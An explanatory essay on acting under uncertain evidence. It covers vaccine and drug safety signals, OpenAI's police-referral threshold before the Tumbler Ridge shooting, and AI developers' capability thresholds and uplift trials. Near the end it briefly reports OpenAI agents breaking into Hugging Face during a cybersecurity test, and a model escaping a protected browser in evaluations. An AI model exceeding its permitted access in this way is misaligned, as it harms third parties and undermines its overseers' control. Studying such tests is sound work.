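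A regulator who required statistical significance would have waited to act. CDC wrote that none of its evidence was conclusive, but that the agreement among the three sources raised strong concerns. It recommended postponing the vaccine until November. The timing made this decision much easier, because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country and CDC expected more data before then. If the vaccine had turned out to be safe, most children would have missed very little protection. The same reports in December would have made a weaker case for postponement, because F would have been higher.

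Larger studies that autumn and afterwards confirmed the link and put the risk at roughly one extra case for every 10,000 infants vaccinated. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

Withdrawal may not have been right everywhere. Rotavirus killed about 20 children a year in the United States but an estimated 600,000 worldwide. A risk of one bowel blockage per 10,000 infants outweighs the vaccine's benefit in a country where almost every child with severe diarrhoea reaches a hospital, but the benefit could far outweigh the risk where many do not. After the American decision, no poor country adopted RotaShield, and the next rotavirus vaccines did not reach the market until the middle of the following decade. The suspension in July was reversible and did little harm, but the permanent loss of the vaccine harmed children in other countries, whom American estimates of F did not include.

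### Six blood clots, April 2021

On April 13, 2021, CDC and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. After about 6.8 million doses had been given in the US, they had six reports of a rare clot in the veins that drain the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that form clots. The patients were women between 18 and 48, and one had died.

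Here too, the number of cases alone was unremarkable. Without any vaccine, such brain clots occur at an estimated rate of about 2 to 16 per million people a year, so 6.8 million people followed for two weeks would be expected to have about 0.5 to 4 cases. The six cases exceeded that range, but a sceptic could attribute the excess to chance and to doctors' heightened attention.

The low platelet counts were much harder to attribute to chance. People with clots usually have enough platelets, and a brain clot with a low count is so unusual that even one or two cases in a fortnight would have been surprising. Each report therefore had a very high likelihood ratio. The prior odds had also risen the week before, when European regulators linked the same combination to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology.

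The harm from pausing was fairly small as well. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine accounted for less than 5% of the doses given in the United States, and most people could get one of the other two vaccines instead. The pause also gave officials time to warn doctors that heparin, the standard treatment for clots, could make this condition worse. That warning could save lives whatever officials later decided about the vaccine.

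By the end of the ten-day pause, officials knew of 15 cases among about 8 million doses, all in women and most of them under 50. Part of the increase came from doctors who heard about the condition through the publicity and reviewed recent patients. The regulators judged that the vaccine would prevent far more deaths than it caused, and allowed vaccination to resume with a warning. In May 2022, with 60 confirmed cases and nine deaths, the FDA restricted the vaccine to adults who could not or would not take another COVID-19 vaccine.

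Critics of the pause feared that it would put people off vaccination. In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans who thought the Johnson & Johnson vaccine safe fell from 52% to 37% within days, while opinion of the other two vaccines hardly changed. A survey that month by the health research organisation KFF found a similar gap between the vaccines, but no fall in the overall share of adults who had been vaccinated or wanted to be as soon as possible. Daily doses did start to decline in mid-April, but many of the keenest people had already been vaccinated by then, and the decline would probably have come anyway. The evidence suggests that the pause did lasting damage to the Johnson & Johnson vaccine and much less to vaccination in general. It is less clear how the pause affected hard-to-reach people for whom a single-dose vaccine had been the most practical option.

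### Rofecoxib and a common disease

Spontaneous reporting works far less well when the side effect is a common disease. Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib, under the name Vioxx, in the United States in 1999, and many of the arthritis patients who took it were at an age when heart attacks are common. A doctor whose 68-year-old patient had a heart attack while taking Vioxx had no particular reason to suspect the drug, and could not tell from the heart attack itself whether the drug had caused it.

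If a drug doubles heart attack risk, a heart attack in a user is only twice as likely as it would be if the drug were harmless. A single case therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2, far lower than that of a brain clot with a low platelet count. Half of the heart attacks among users would have happened without the drug, and nobody could tell which half. The details that help with other reports don't help here, since a doctor cannot stop the drug to see whether a heart attack goes away. Statistical screening can also miss the risk, because a drug that raises it by half will tend to have a proportional reporting ratio of about 1.5 and stay below a threshold of 2 however many reports come in. EMA keeps a list of serious conditions that staff review whatever the statistics show, but the list excludes conditions that are common in the general population.

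Better evidence had to come from trials, which compare people who take the drug with similar people who do not. In November 2000, Merck's researchers published VIGOR, a trial that gave about 4,000 patients rofecoxib and a similar number naproxen, an older painkiller. By the final count, 20 patients on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen had heart attacks.

Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. This was possible in principle, since naproxen affects platelets somewhat as aspirin does. But to account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, several times the effect of aspirin. The trial had also used twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, so its result did not apply directly to most patients. Only a trial against a placebo could show whether Merck's drug was harmful or naproxen was protective.

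The FDA and Merck agreed on new label wording about heart risks in April 2002, 17 months after VIGOR appeared. The decisive result came from a Merck trial of whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel, in which 46 of 1,287 patients on the drug had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004. FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

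The FDA was right not to rely on individual reports of heart attacks, and a lower screening threshold would mostly have produced noise. The failure came after the VIGOR trial. Its result was too uncertain to justify a ban, but it easily justified a prominent warning, advice against prescribing the drug to heart patients who had alternatives, and a trial designed to measure heart risk. At the time, the FDA could not order a company to run such a trial on an approved drug. Congress gave it that power in 2007, along with the power to order safety changes to labels. In effect, these powers gave the agency the middle steps of a graded response.

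### How often are regulators' alarms false?

Early action on the rotavirus and Johnson & Johnson vaccines turned out to be justified. Other such cases would be easy to find, but they don't show how often regulators act on harms that prove imaginary. The best-known attempt to find out is a chapter by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), a report by the European Environment Agency. The chapter covers health and environmental regulation, not only medicines.

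Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and found 88 cases in which someone had claimed that a regulation was a false alarm. They checked each against the scientific evidence and judged only four to be false alarms: the 1976 American campaign to vaccinate the population against a swine flu epidemic that never came, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and the response to a fungal disease of maize. In the other cases, the risk was real, scientists still disagreed about it, the authorities had never regulated it, or the complaint was that the regulation had created another risk.

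Hansen and Tickner confirmed only four of the 88 accusations that regulators had raised a false alarm, or under 5%. This shows that people who accuse regulators of overreacting are often wrong, or at least premature. It does not show how often regulators raise false alarms, because calculating that rate would require a list of all precautionary regulations, including those that nobody criticised.

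Hansen and Tickner's way of sorting the cases is also open to dispute. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *But Is It True?* (1995), judging most of the environmental scares he examined to be false, unproven or trivial. Much of the disagreement is about how to treat unproven cases. Wildavsky counted a lack of good evidence against the alarm, while Hansen and Tickner left such cases open. The same argument over the burden of proof divided the FAA from other aviation regulators in March 2019. Leaving out regulations that merely replaced one risk with another also makes the regulators' record look better than it was, since families harmed by the new risk were still harmed by the regulators' decision.

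A fairer count would follow every signal from when it was first raised, which EMA's figures partly allow. By the end of 2025, its committee had reached an outcome on 39 of that year's signals, and 12 of them (about 31%) needed only routine monitoring. Some of those 12 may still turn out to be real side effects, and the rate may be different for signals that took longer to assess.

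## 2025 to 2026: OpenAI, the police and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 in British Columbia, Canada. The attacker's mother and half-brother died at home, and five students and an education assistant died at the local secondary school. Eight months earlier, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had banned the attacker's account over conversations about gun violence. Some of its staff had considered telling the police, but the company did not contact them until after the shooting.

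A doctor can report a suspected side effect to a drug regulator without showing that the drug caused it. OpenAI set itself a much stricter standard for reporting users. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, OpenAI told the police only when its reviewers found "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

### The ban of June 2025

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the events in a February 26 letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account for breaking the rules. On whether to tell the police, O'Leary wrote that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

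The Wall Street Journal revealed the staff debate ten days after the shooting. About a dozen employees had reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to a summary of the newspaper's report in Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson is a law firm that represents victims, but insauga's *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. shooting incident, minister says* (2026) also relays that employees considered alerting the authorities.

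British Columbia has since made the stronger claim in a lawsuit that the reviewers judged the user a credible risk and recommended a referral, and that leaders refused because the case did not meet a "higher threshold", according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. If the reviewers recommended it as a group, the leaders overruled the people who had read the conversations, much as FBI headquarters overruled its Minneapolis office in 2001, whereas if only some of the dozen wanted to call the police, the leaders settled a disagreement among their staff.

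The conversations would help to settle how strong the warning was, but they are not public. OpenAI gave them to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, after the shooting. It has refused to show them to the provincial government, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). The B.C. government (2026) was therefore relying on other people's accounts when it described the conversations in early September as "explicit, flagged threats".

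After the shooting, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account, and the company gave the police that account's details. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but it had missed this one. A ban is easy to impose and reverse, so it suits a weak signal, but even an effective ban only keeps a dangerous person off ChatGPT and doesn't protect the people they might attack.

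### Target, means and timing

A risk is credible if the person might really carry out the violence, and imminent if they might do so soon. To judge both, threat assessors commonly look for a target, a means and a time. For example, someone who has chosen a school, a gun and a date is doing much more than expressing anger or fantasizing.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria "more flexible" because a user may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. This implies that reviewers had previously given those details a lot of weight. OpenAI has not published the earlier criteria, so it is unclear whether reviewers had required all three. The absence of these details from a conversation is weak evidence that no plan exists, since an attacker has little reason to tell a chatbot everything.

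O'Leary's explanation also differs slightly from the rule, under which the test was a credible and imminent risk. She wrote that OpenAI had found no credible and imminent planning, but a person can be dangerous without having described a plan. If the reviewers were looking for a plan, they applied a stricter test than the written one, as FBI headquarters did with its "recognized" groups and some Prevent officers did with ideology.

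The attack came eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who knew its exact date could have said in June 2025 that it was not imminent. Requiring imminence makes sense before the police break down a door, because they have time to look for more evidence if the danger is further off. But that time is wasted if nobody tells the police until the danger is imminent. After meeting OpenAI's executives, Solomon described a standard that did not mention imminence. He said Canadians expected companies to escalate "credible warning signs of potential violence", according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026).

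O'Leary wrote that, under the revised criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today. Nobody outside the company can check this because the detailed criteria are still private, and she made the statement sixteen days after the shooting, when the outcome was already known. The published standard has barely changed. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post from April, still makes notification depend on "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The revision changed the evidence that reviewers may accept as showing such a risk, so its effect depends on how they use that freedom.

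O'Leary dated OpenAI's work with outside experts on the revised criteria to "several months ago", which suggests that the company had begun to loosen them before the shooting. If the looser version already covered the June account, OpenAI could have found it by reviewing closed cases. Her letter does not mention such a review. According to The Logic, a Canadian business news site, Solomon asked OpenAI in March to reassess the conversations it had flagged over the previous year, and said that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had told him this was already under way. When an agency lowers a threshold, it should normally reopen recent cases that fell between the old level and the new one.

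### A private rule and what the police can know

The police could not have assessed the conversations in 2025 because they did not know about them. Governments can ask OpenAI for a user's data, but they have to suspect the user first. OpenAI received ten emergency requests from governments in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It received another 28 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. Such requests help with an investigation that has already started, so they cannot replace a warning from the company.

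OpenAI was free to give that warning. Canada's federal privacy law for businesses lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. OpenAI's privacy policy also allowed it to share data with the authorities to protect the public, as Tom's Hardware reports from the complaint, but left the decision to the company. Congress set the FBI's surveillance test, and Parliament and the Home Office set Prevent's. Canadians had no say in OpenAI's test, and Solomon had to call its executives to Ottawa to find out how it worked. After attending that meeting, Sean Fraser, the justice minister, said there were "systemic issues" with how the company assessed credibility and imminence, according to The Logic.

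A company that sets its own threshold will also tend to focus on the consequences for itself. Before the shooting, a needless referral could have damaged the trust of OpenAI users who thought their conversations were private, while a missed threat would mostly have harmed strangers. Since the shooting, a missed threat can also bring dozens of lawsuits and a summons from a minister. A needless referral still mainly harms the user, who may never learn why the police came. OpenAI may now be under pressure to report too much, which is no more likely to produce the right threshold than the earlier pressure to report too little.

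### What a referral could have added

British Columbia asserts in its lawsuit against OpenAI that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", as quoted in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. But news reports after the shooting said that officers had already visited the family's home and had once removed firearms from it. If those reports are right, the police already knew of possible danger in the household, and a referral from OpenAI would have been one more warning.

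It could still have been valuable. The police knew about the visits and the guns, while OpenAI knew what the user had been writing about gun violence. Neither had the other's information. The conversations did not come from the people who had called the police before, so they were nearly independent evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI held a name, an e-mail address and an approximate location for both accounts, so the police could probably have matched the user to their own files.

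Canadian law then offered the police several options, most of which did not require an imminent attack.

| Step | What it requires | Must the danger be imminent? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tells the police (2025 rule) | An imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm | Yes |
| Police check their records | A reason connected with their duties | No |
| Police visit and ask questions | No warrant, but the person can refuse to talk | No |
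| Police take the person to a doctor (British Columbia's Mental Health Act) | An apparent mental disorder, and behaviour likely to endanger the person or others | Not in so many words |
| Police search for and seize weapons with a warrant (Criminal Code) | Reasonable grounds to believe that the person has a weapon and that this is undesirable for safety | No |
| A judge bans the person from having guns for up to five years | Reasonable grounds to believe that having them is undesirable for safety | No |

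OpenAI's rule for reporting to the police was stricter about imminence than the law's rule for seizing a gun. In a graded response, the threshold for reporting should be the lower of the two, because a report lets the police decide whether they have grounds for anything more.

Even so, the police might not have had grounds to act. A judge might have treated violent scenarios typed into a chatbot as fiction, though hearing about the earlier visits would have made that less likely. The weapons warrant applies to a person who possesses a weapon, which is harder to show when the guns in a house belong to someone else. After seizing weapons, the police must also apply to a court within 30 days to keep them from the owner. Van Rootselaar took two guns on the day of the attack, according to The New York Times (2026). A referral in June would have prevented the shooting this way only if the police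 had found those guns, or stopped the attacker from getting them, and the restriction had lasted until February.

The police can also do little with a good warning, as Lancashire officers did when they found Rudakubana with a knife in 2022. A referral from OpenAI would probably have led to a records check and a visit, with a real chance of further action. The province's phrase "could have prevented" is fair, but the evidence made public so far does not show that a referral would have prevented the shooting.

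### The apology, the lawsuits and the duty to warn

Altman apologised to the town in April 2026 (Turki, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, 2026). "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", he wrote in a letter (Michigan Public, 2026). A few days later, OpenAI published its commitments on community safety. It said that trained staff assess flagged conversations in context, that more serious cases get a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and that mental health experts help with difficult ones. It also promised to let adult users name a trusted contact who could be notified if the user seemed to need support. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised the post for not mentioning Tumbler Ridge. Much of the post's material on the police had already appeared in O'Leary's February letter, which also promised direct contacts with Canadian police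 forces, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds in the automated systems.

Seven families of people killed or injured sued OpenAI and Altman in California that month. On September 2, another thirty people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed suits accusing executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). British Columbia and the local school board sued on September 21. They want OpenAI to pay costs including policing, health care and a new school, and are asking the court to order changes to ChatGPT.

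The province's main claim is that OpenAI had a duty to warn the police. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, notes that the complaint relies on no statute and that no court has ever applied such a duty to an AI company. The complaint starts from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a student told his psychologist at a university clinic that he meant to kill a young woman, and killed her two months later. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The case also gives reason to doubt that one call to the police would have been enough to prevent the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because the psychologist had called the campus police, who briefly detained the student, decided that he was rational and let him go.

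To extend that duty to OpenAI, a court would have to find that a chatbot company's relationship with a user is similar enough to a therapist's with a patient. OpenAI does not diagnose its users or see them in person, but it reads some of their conversations and can close their accounts. The court would also have to decide who was owed the warning. In later cases, California courts have mostly limited the duty to threats against people the therapist could identify, and have been reluctant to require warnings about dangers to the general public. It therefore matters whether the conversations pointed to particular people, which the public does not know. The newsletter kylaleelawyer, written by a lawyer, calls failure to warn a real but difficult theory.

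The province also claims that OpenAI took on a duty to detect and refer threats carefully when it publicly undertook to do so, and that the company kept supplying ChatGPT to someone it had already banned for violent misuse. If the first argument succeeds, it could have the unwelcome effect of letting companies reduce their liability by promising less. OpenAI has not yet responded to the substance of any of the Tumbler Ridge suits, and says British Columbia is the right place to do so.

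A statute could create a clearer duty, and Canadian ministers raised the idea early. Fraser threatened legislation unless OpenAI quickly changed its approach, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Osman (2026) reported in February that the federal government was drafting privacy and online harms bills but had not decided whether they would cover chatbots. In September, British Columbia's attorney general still said the law had not kept pace with AI, and she asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable for crimes arising from their technology. Such an amendment would punish a company after an attack but would not by itself specify which conversations to report.

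### More than 200 referrals

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no breakdown of the figure. OpenAI did not say which countries were involved, how many referrals led to an arrest, or how many it had made in earlier quarters. The number therefore cannot show whether OpenAI lowered its threshold for referrals after Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so the total is roughly one referral per million users or fewer, which is too few to overwhelm the police.

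OpenAI said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag and an order to keep away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The case may well be a success, but it also shows that a referral can lead to weeks in custody before a court has decided the case. OpenAI chose both examples itself, so they are weak evidence about the other 200 or so referrals.

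The same announcement added some milder measures. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on seriously harming someone, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes their teenager's account over violence. These steps fill part of the gap between a silent ban and a call to the police, but they would help less with an adult whose family does not know about the account.

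OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027 and every six months after that. It has not promised to include referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. The most useful figures would be how many referrals the police considered worth following up, and how many people hurt someone after OpenAI banned them for violence but did not refer them to the police. OpenAI would need help from the police to produce either figure.

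### A duty defined by content

OpenAI sends far more reports about sexual material involving children than about threats of violence. In the first half of 2026 it sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearing house. That is about 63,000 a quarter, or roughly 300 times the number of police referrals it announced for the autumn disclosure. The comparison is rough because OpenAI may send several reports about one user or image, and it also counts later additions to a report.

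The company has little discretion over apparent child sexual abuse material. American law requires online services to report it once they know about it, and NCMEC reviews the reports and passes them to the police. Possessing the material is a crime, so a reviewer needs to establish only what an image shows and does not have to predict what the user will do next. A description of a shooting is usually legal, and its importance depends almost entirely on what the writer intends. A law that required companies to report every conversation about gun violence would mostly produce reports about novelists, gamers, students and people upset by the news.

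A company can also learn from its mistakes more easily with abusive images than with violent conversations. OpenAI released a new detector for abusive images in November 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in early tests the detector flagged 48% fewer images and still found the same number of abusive ones. That nearly doubles the share of flags that are correct. The developers could measure this because a trained person can look at an image and say whether the flag was right, whereas usually nobody finds out whether a flag on a violent conversation was right.

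Part of the child-safety system could still be copied. A specialist body could receive warnings from several AI companies, combine those about the same person and pass the serious ones to the police. It could therefore accept weaker evidence than a local police force could handle. But it would hold a large file of people who had done nothing illegal, and the history of the American watchlist suggests that removing a name from such a file is harder than adding one.

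### Objections to telling the police more often

Real attackers are so rare that even a good detector will mostly flag harmless people, and a police visit can harm them. In 2020 a police officer in New Brunswick shot dead Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, during a wellness check. This risk is a good argument against sending officers to someone's door based on a chatbot conversation alone. It is a weaker argument against reporting the conversation, because the police can check their own records first and leave most people alone. This requires them to treat a referral as a reason to check, not as a finding that someone is dangerous.

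The privacy objection is broader. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that the better response to Tumbler Ridge is to make AI companies more open about their practices. People tell chatbots things they would not put in an e-mail, and a company that reports freely to the police is conducting surveillance that no judge has authorised. The reply is that the company's own staff already read flagged conversations, so the choice in June 2025 was only about who else should see them. Transparency would not have told the RCMP about this user, but it would have let Canadians object to the imminence requirement before the shooting. It is also hard to see how anyone can judge whether the rule respects privacy while the criteria are secret.

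Bias could enter when the software flags a conversation, when a reviewer reads it, and when the police decide how to respond. A system might misread slang or text written in a second language, or treat signs of mental illness as signs of danger. Officials in the Southport case made the opposite mistake, treating signs of danger as signs of autism. Expert reviewers can help prevent both mistakes. OpenAI says it uses them, but outsiders cannot tell whether they make the results fairer without figures on whom the company flags, bans and refers to the police.

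The last objection is that people with violent thoughts will stop talking about them if they expect to be reported to the police. Therapists raised the same fear about *Tarasoff*, and there is some evidence for it. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared American states before and after they adopted duty-to-warn rules, and estimated that a mandatory duty raised homicides by about 5%. That is only one statistical study, and states that adopted the duty may have differed in other ways. ChatGPT is not a therapist, so it is also uncertain how much protection is lost when a violent person stops confiding in it. But the objection favours a narrow rule over a broad one. For example, OpenAI could report to the police only accounts that its reviewers have banned over violence and still consider a credible risk, whether or not an attack seems imminent. That would leave alone nearly everyone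 who uses ChatGPT to talk through anger or fear. Whether it would have covered the Tumbler Ridge account depends on what the reviewers concluded in June 2025, which OpenAI and the province still dispute.

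## AI capability thresholds when tests are inconclusive

OpenAI's reviewers had to judge what a ChatGPT user might do. AI developers must make a similar judgement about their models, because a model that can help a biology student might also help someone make a weapon. The largest developers have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to add particular safeguards.

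Tests often fail to show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A developer following a proof rule adds safeguards only once tests show that the model has the dangerous capability, while one following a "cannot rule out" rule adds them unless tests show that the model lacks it. Aviation regulators faced a similar choice about the burden of proof after the second 737 MAX crash.

### If-then commitments

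Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the original idea as "if-then" commitments. If a model exceeded a certain capability level, then Anthropic would introduce a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic calls these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs), while OpenAI rates models "High" or "Critical" for each type of danger.

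| Threshold | What the model could do | First model treated as reaching it | What the developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Substantially help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule it out |
| OpenAI, High (biology) | Meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No definitive evidence |
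| OpenAI, Critical (cybersecurity) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal | GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Could not rule it out on August 7, and judged that the model had the capability by September 1 |

### Claude Opus 4 and the 2.8 limit

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, it said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required the stricter level for any model that the company had not shown to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold. Anthropic later explained that, because test results had improved, it "could no longer confidently rule out" that Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

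One of the tests shows how close the decision was. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *Claude 4*, an online primer on the models, reports that the control group scored 25% and the group using Opus 4 scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 percentage points. The second score is about 2.5 times the first, just below Anthropic's limit of 2.8 times.

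Opus 4 would have passed under a proof rule. But if both scores were off by the full 13 points in opposite directions, the true ratio could have been as low as 1.3 (50% against 38%) or as high as 6.3 (76% against 12%). The test was too imprecise to distinguish a model well below the limit from one at more than twice the limit, so Anthropic had good reason not to rely on the measured ratio of 2.5.

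The safeguards were also a fairly small burden. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls against theft of the model, and software that screens questions and answers for a narrow class of dangerous weapons information. It acknowledged that the screening might sometimes block legitimate questions. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not certain the model posed a severe risk but had not ruled it out. Because a false alarm means a few blocked questions and a missed threat could mean an epidemic, the decision rule favours acting on a small probability of harm.

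### ChatGPT agent and gradual progress

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use software by itself. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rates the agent High in biology but says OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that it had reached that level.

The results were mixed. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, every model OpenAI tested beat the average human score of 40%, including the much older GPT-4o, so the test no longer distinguished between models. On open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, the agent did better than earlier models but worse than the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. It answered four of ten very hard questions from the research group SecureBio that depended on searching the literature, while its predecessor, o3, averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly help graduate students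 with laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set back a semi-experienced person by months.

OpenAI based its decision on the direction of these results. Its previous models were already close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several gains that each looked minor could together carry a model across. Prevent officers did not combine Rudakubana's three referrals in this way. The comparison is inexact because the referrals were three pieces of evidence about one person, whereas each new model was more capable than the last. But a developer that checked only whether each new model was much more dangerous than the previous one could cross any threshold without noticing.

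According to Fortune (2025), an OpenAI staff member said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive safeguards. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the rating as a model for other developers. OpenAI gave the same reason for treating GPT-5 as High that August.

### Astra's 25 days

An earlier OpenAI post said the company was already planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, said the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the next level, Critical, for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's autonomous work for risky actions. By August 18, OpenAI's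 *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical threshold.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company gave Astra the Critical rating on September 1. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and during that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary account.

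The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the September post describes successful attacks on only a few, so the rating still required some extrapolation. But it was much better supported than the biology ratings. Testers can check whether a model can break into a real browser on an isolated computer. They cannot responsibly test whether it helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen, so they use quizzes, written plans and harmless experiments instead. Being able to test cyberattacks directly probably explains why the doubt about Astra lasted only 25 days. In July 2026, 14 months after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic still wrote that it would "treat" its newest model, Claude Opus 5, as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons.

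Under a rule requiring proof, OpenAI would have had no duty to tighten its controls on Astra until September. The threshold caused only part of the model's delay. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks because other OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July.

### Novices in a real laboratory

After the Opus 4 decision, Ho and Berg asked whether developers' tests measure how much a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks resembling the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus not known to cause disease. Half the participants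 could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The trial was too small for this result to be very reassuring. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds of success 64% of the time. If the models made no difference, it would correctly find no significant difference about 95% of the time. That finding is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely if the models make no difference as if they double the odds. Someone who considered those two possibilities equally likely before the trial should now think a doubling is about 40% likely.

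Other results suggested a modest benefit. The group with AI models did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI assistance multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, though it uses much more of the data.

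The table applies both rules to that estimate, requiring 95% confidence to show something or rule it out. The researchers calculated the chance in the first row, and the other two chances come from fitting a bell curve to their interval on a logarithmic scale.

| Threshold for the increase in success | Chance that the true increase is larger | Proof rule | "Cannot rule out" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
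| Any increase | 85% | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| 2 times | about 13% | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| 2.8 times | about 1.5% | No safeguards | No safeguards |

The "cannot rule out" rule needs a numerical limit, just as the proof rule does. Under the limit of 2.8 that Anthropic used for written plans, the trial would narrowly clear the models, but nobody has shown that this limit suits laboratory work. OpenAI's threshold, "meaningfully help", has no number, so the trial result cannot settle whether a model has reached it.

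The 95% standard also does not account for the stakes. If an increase above 2.8 made unprotected models 999 times as harmful as needless safeguards, the decision rule would require safeguards even at a 0.1% probability of such an increase, far below the 1.5% in the table. That ratio is hard to choose because the harm depends on how many people would try to make a weapon and how often they would fail for other reasons.

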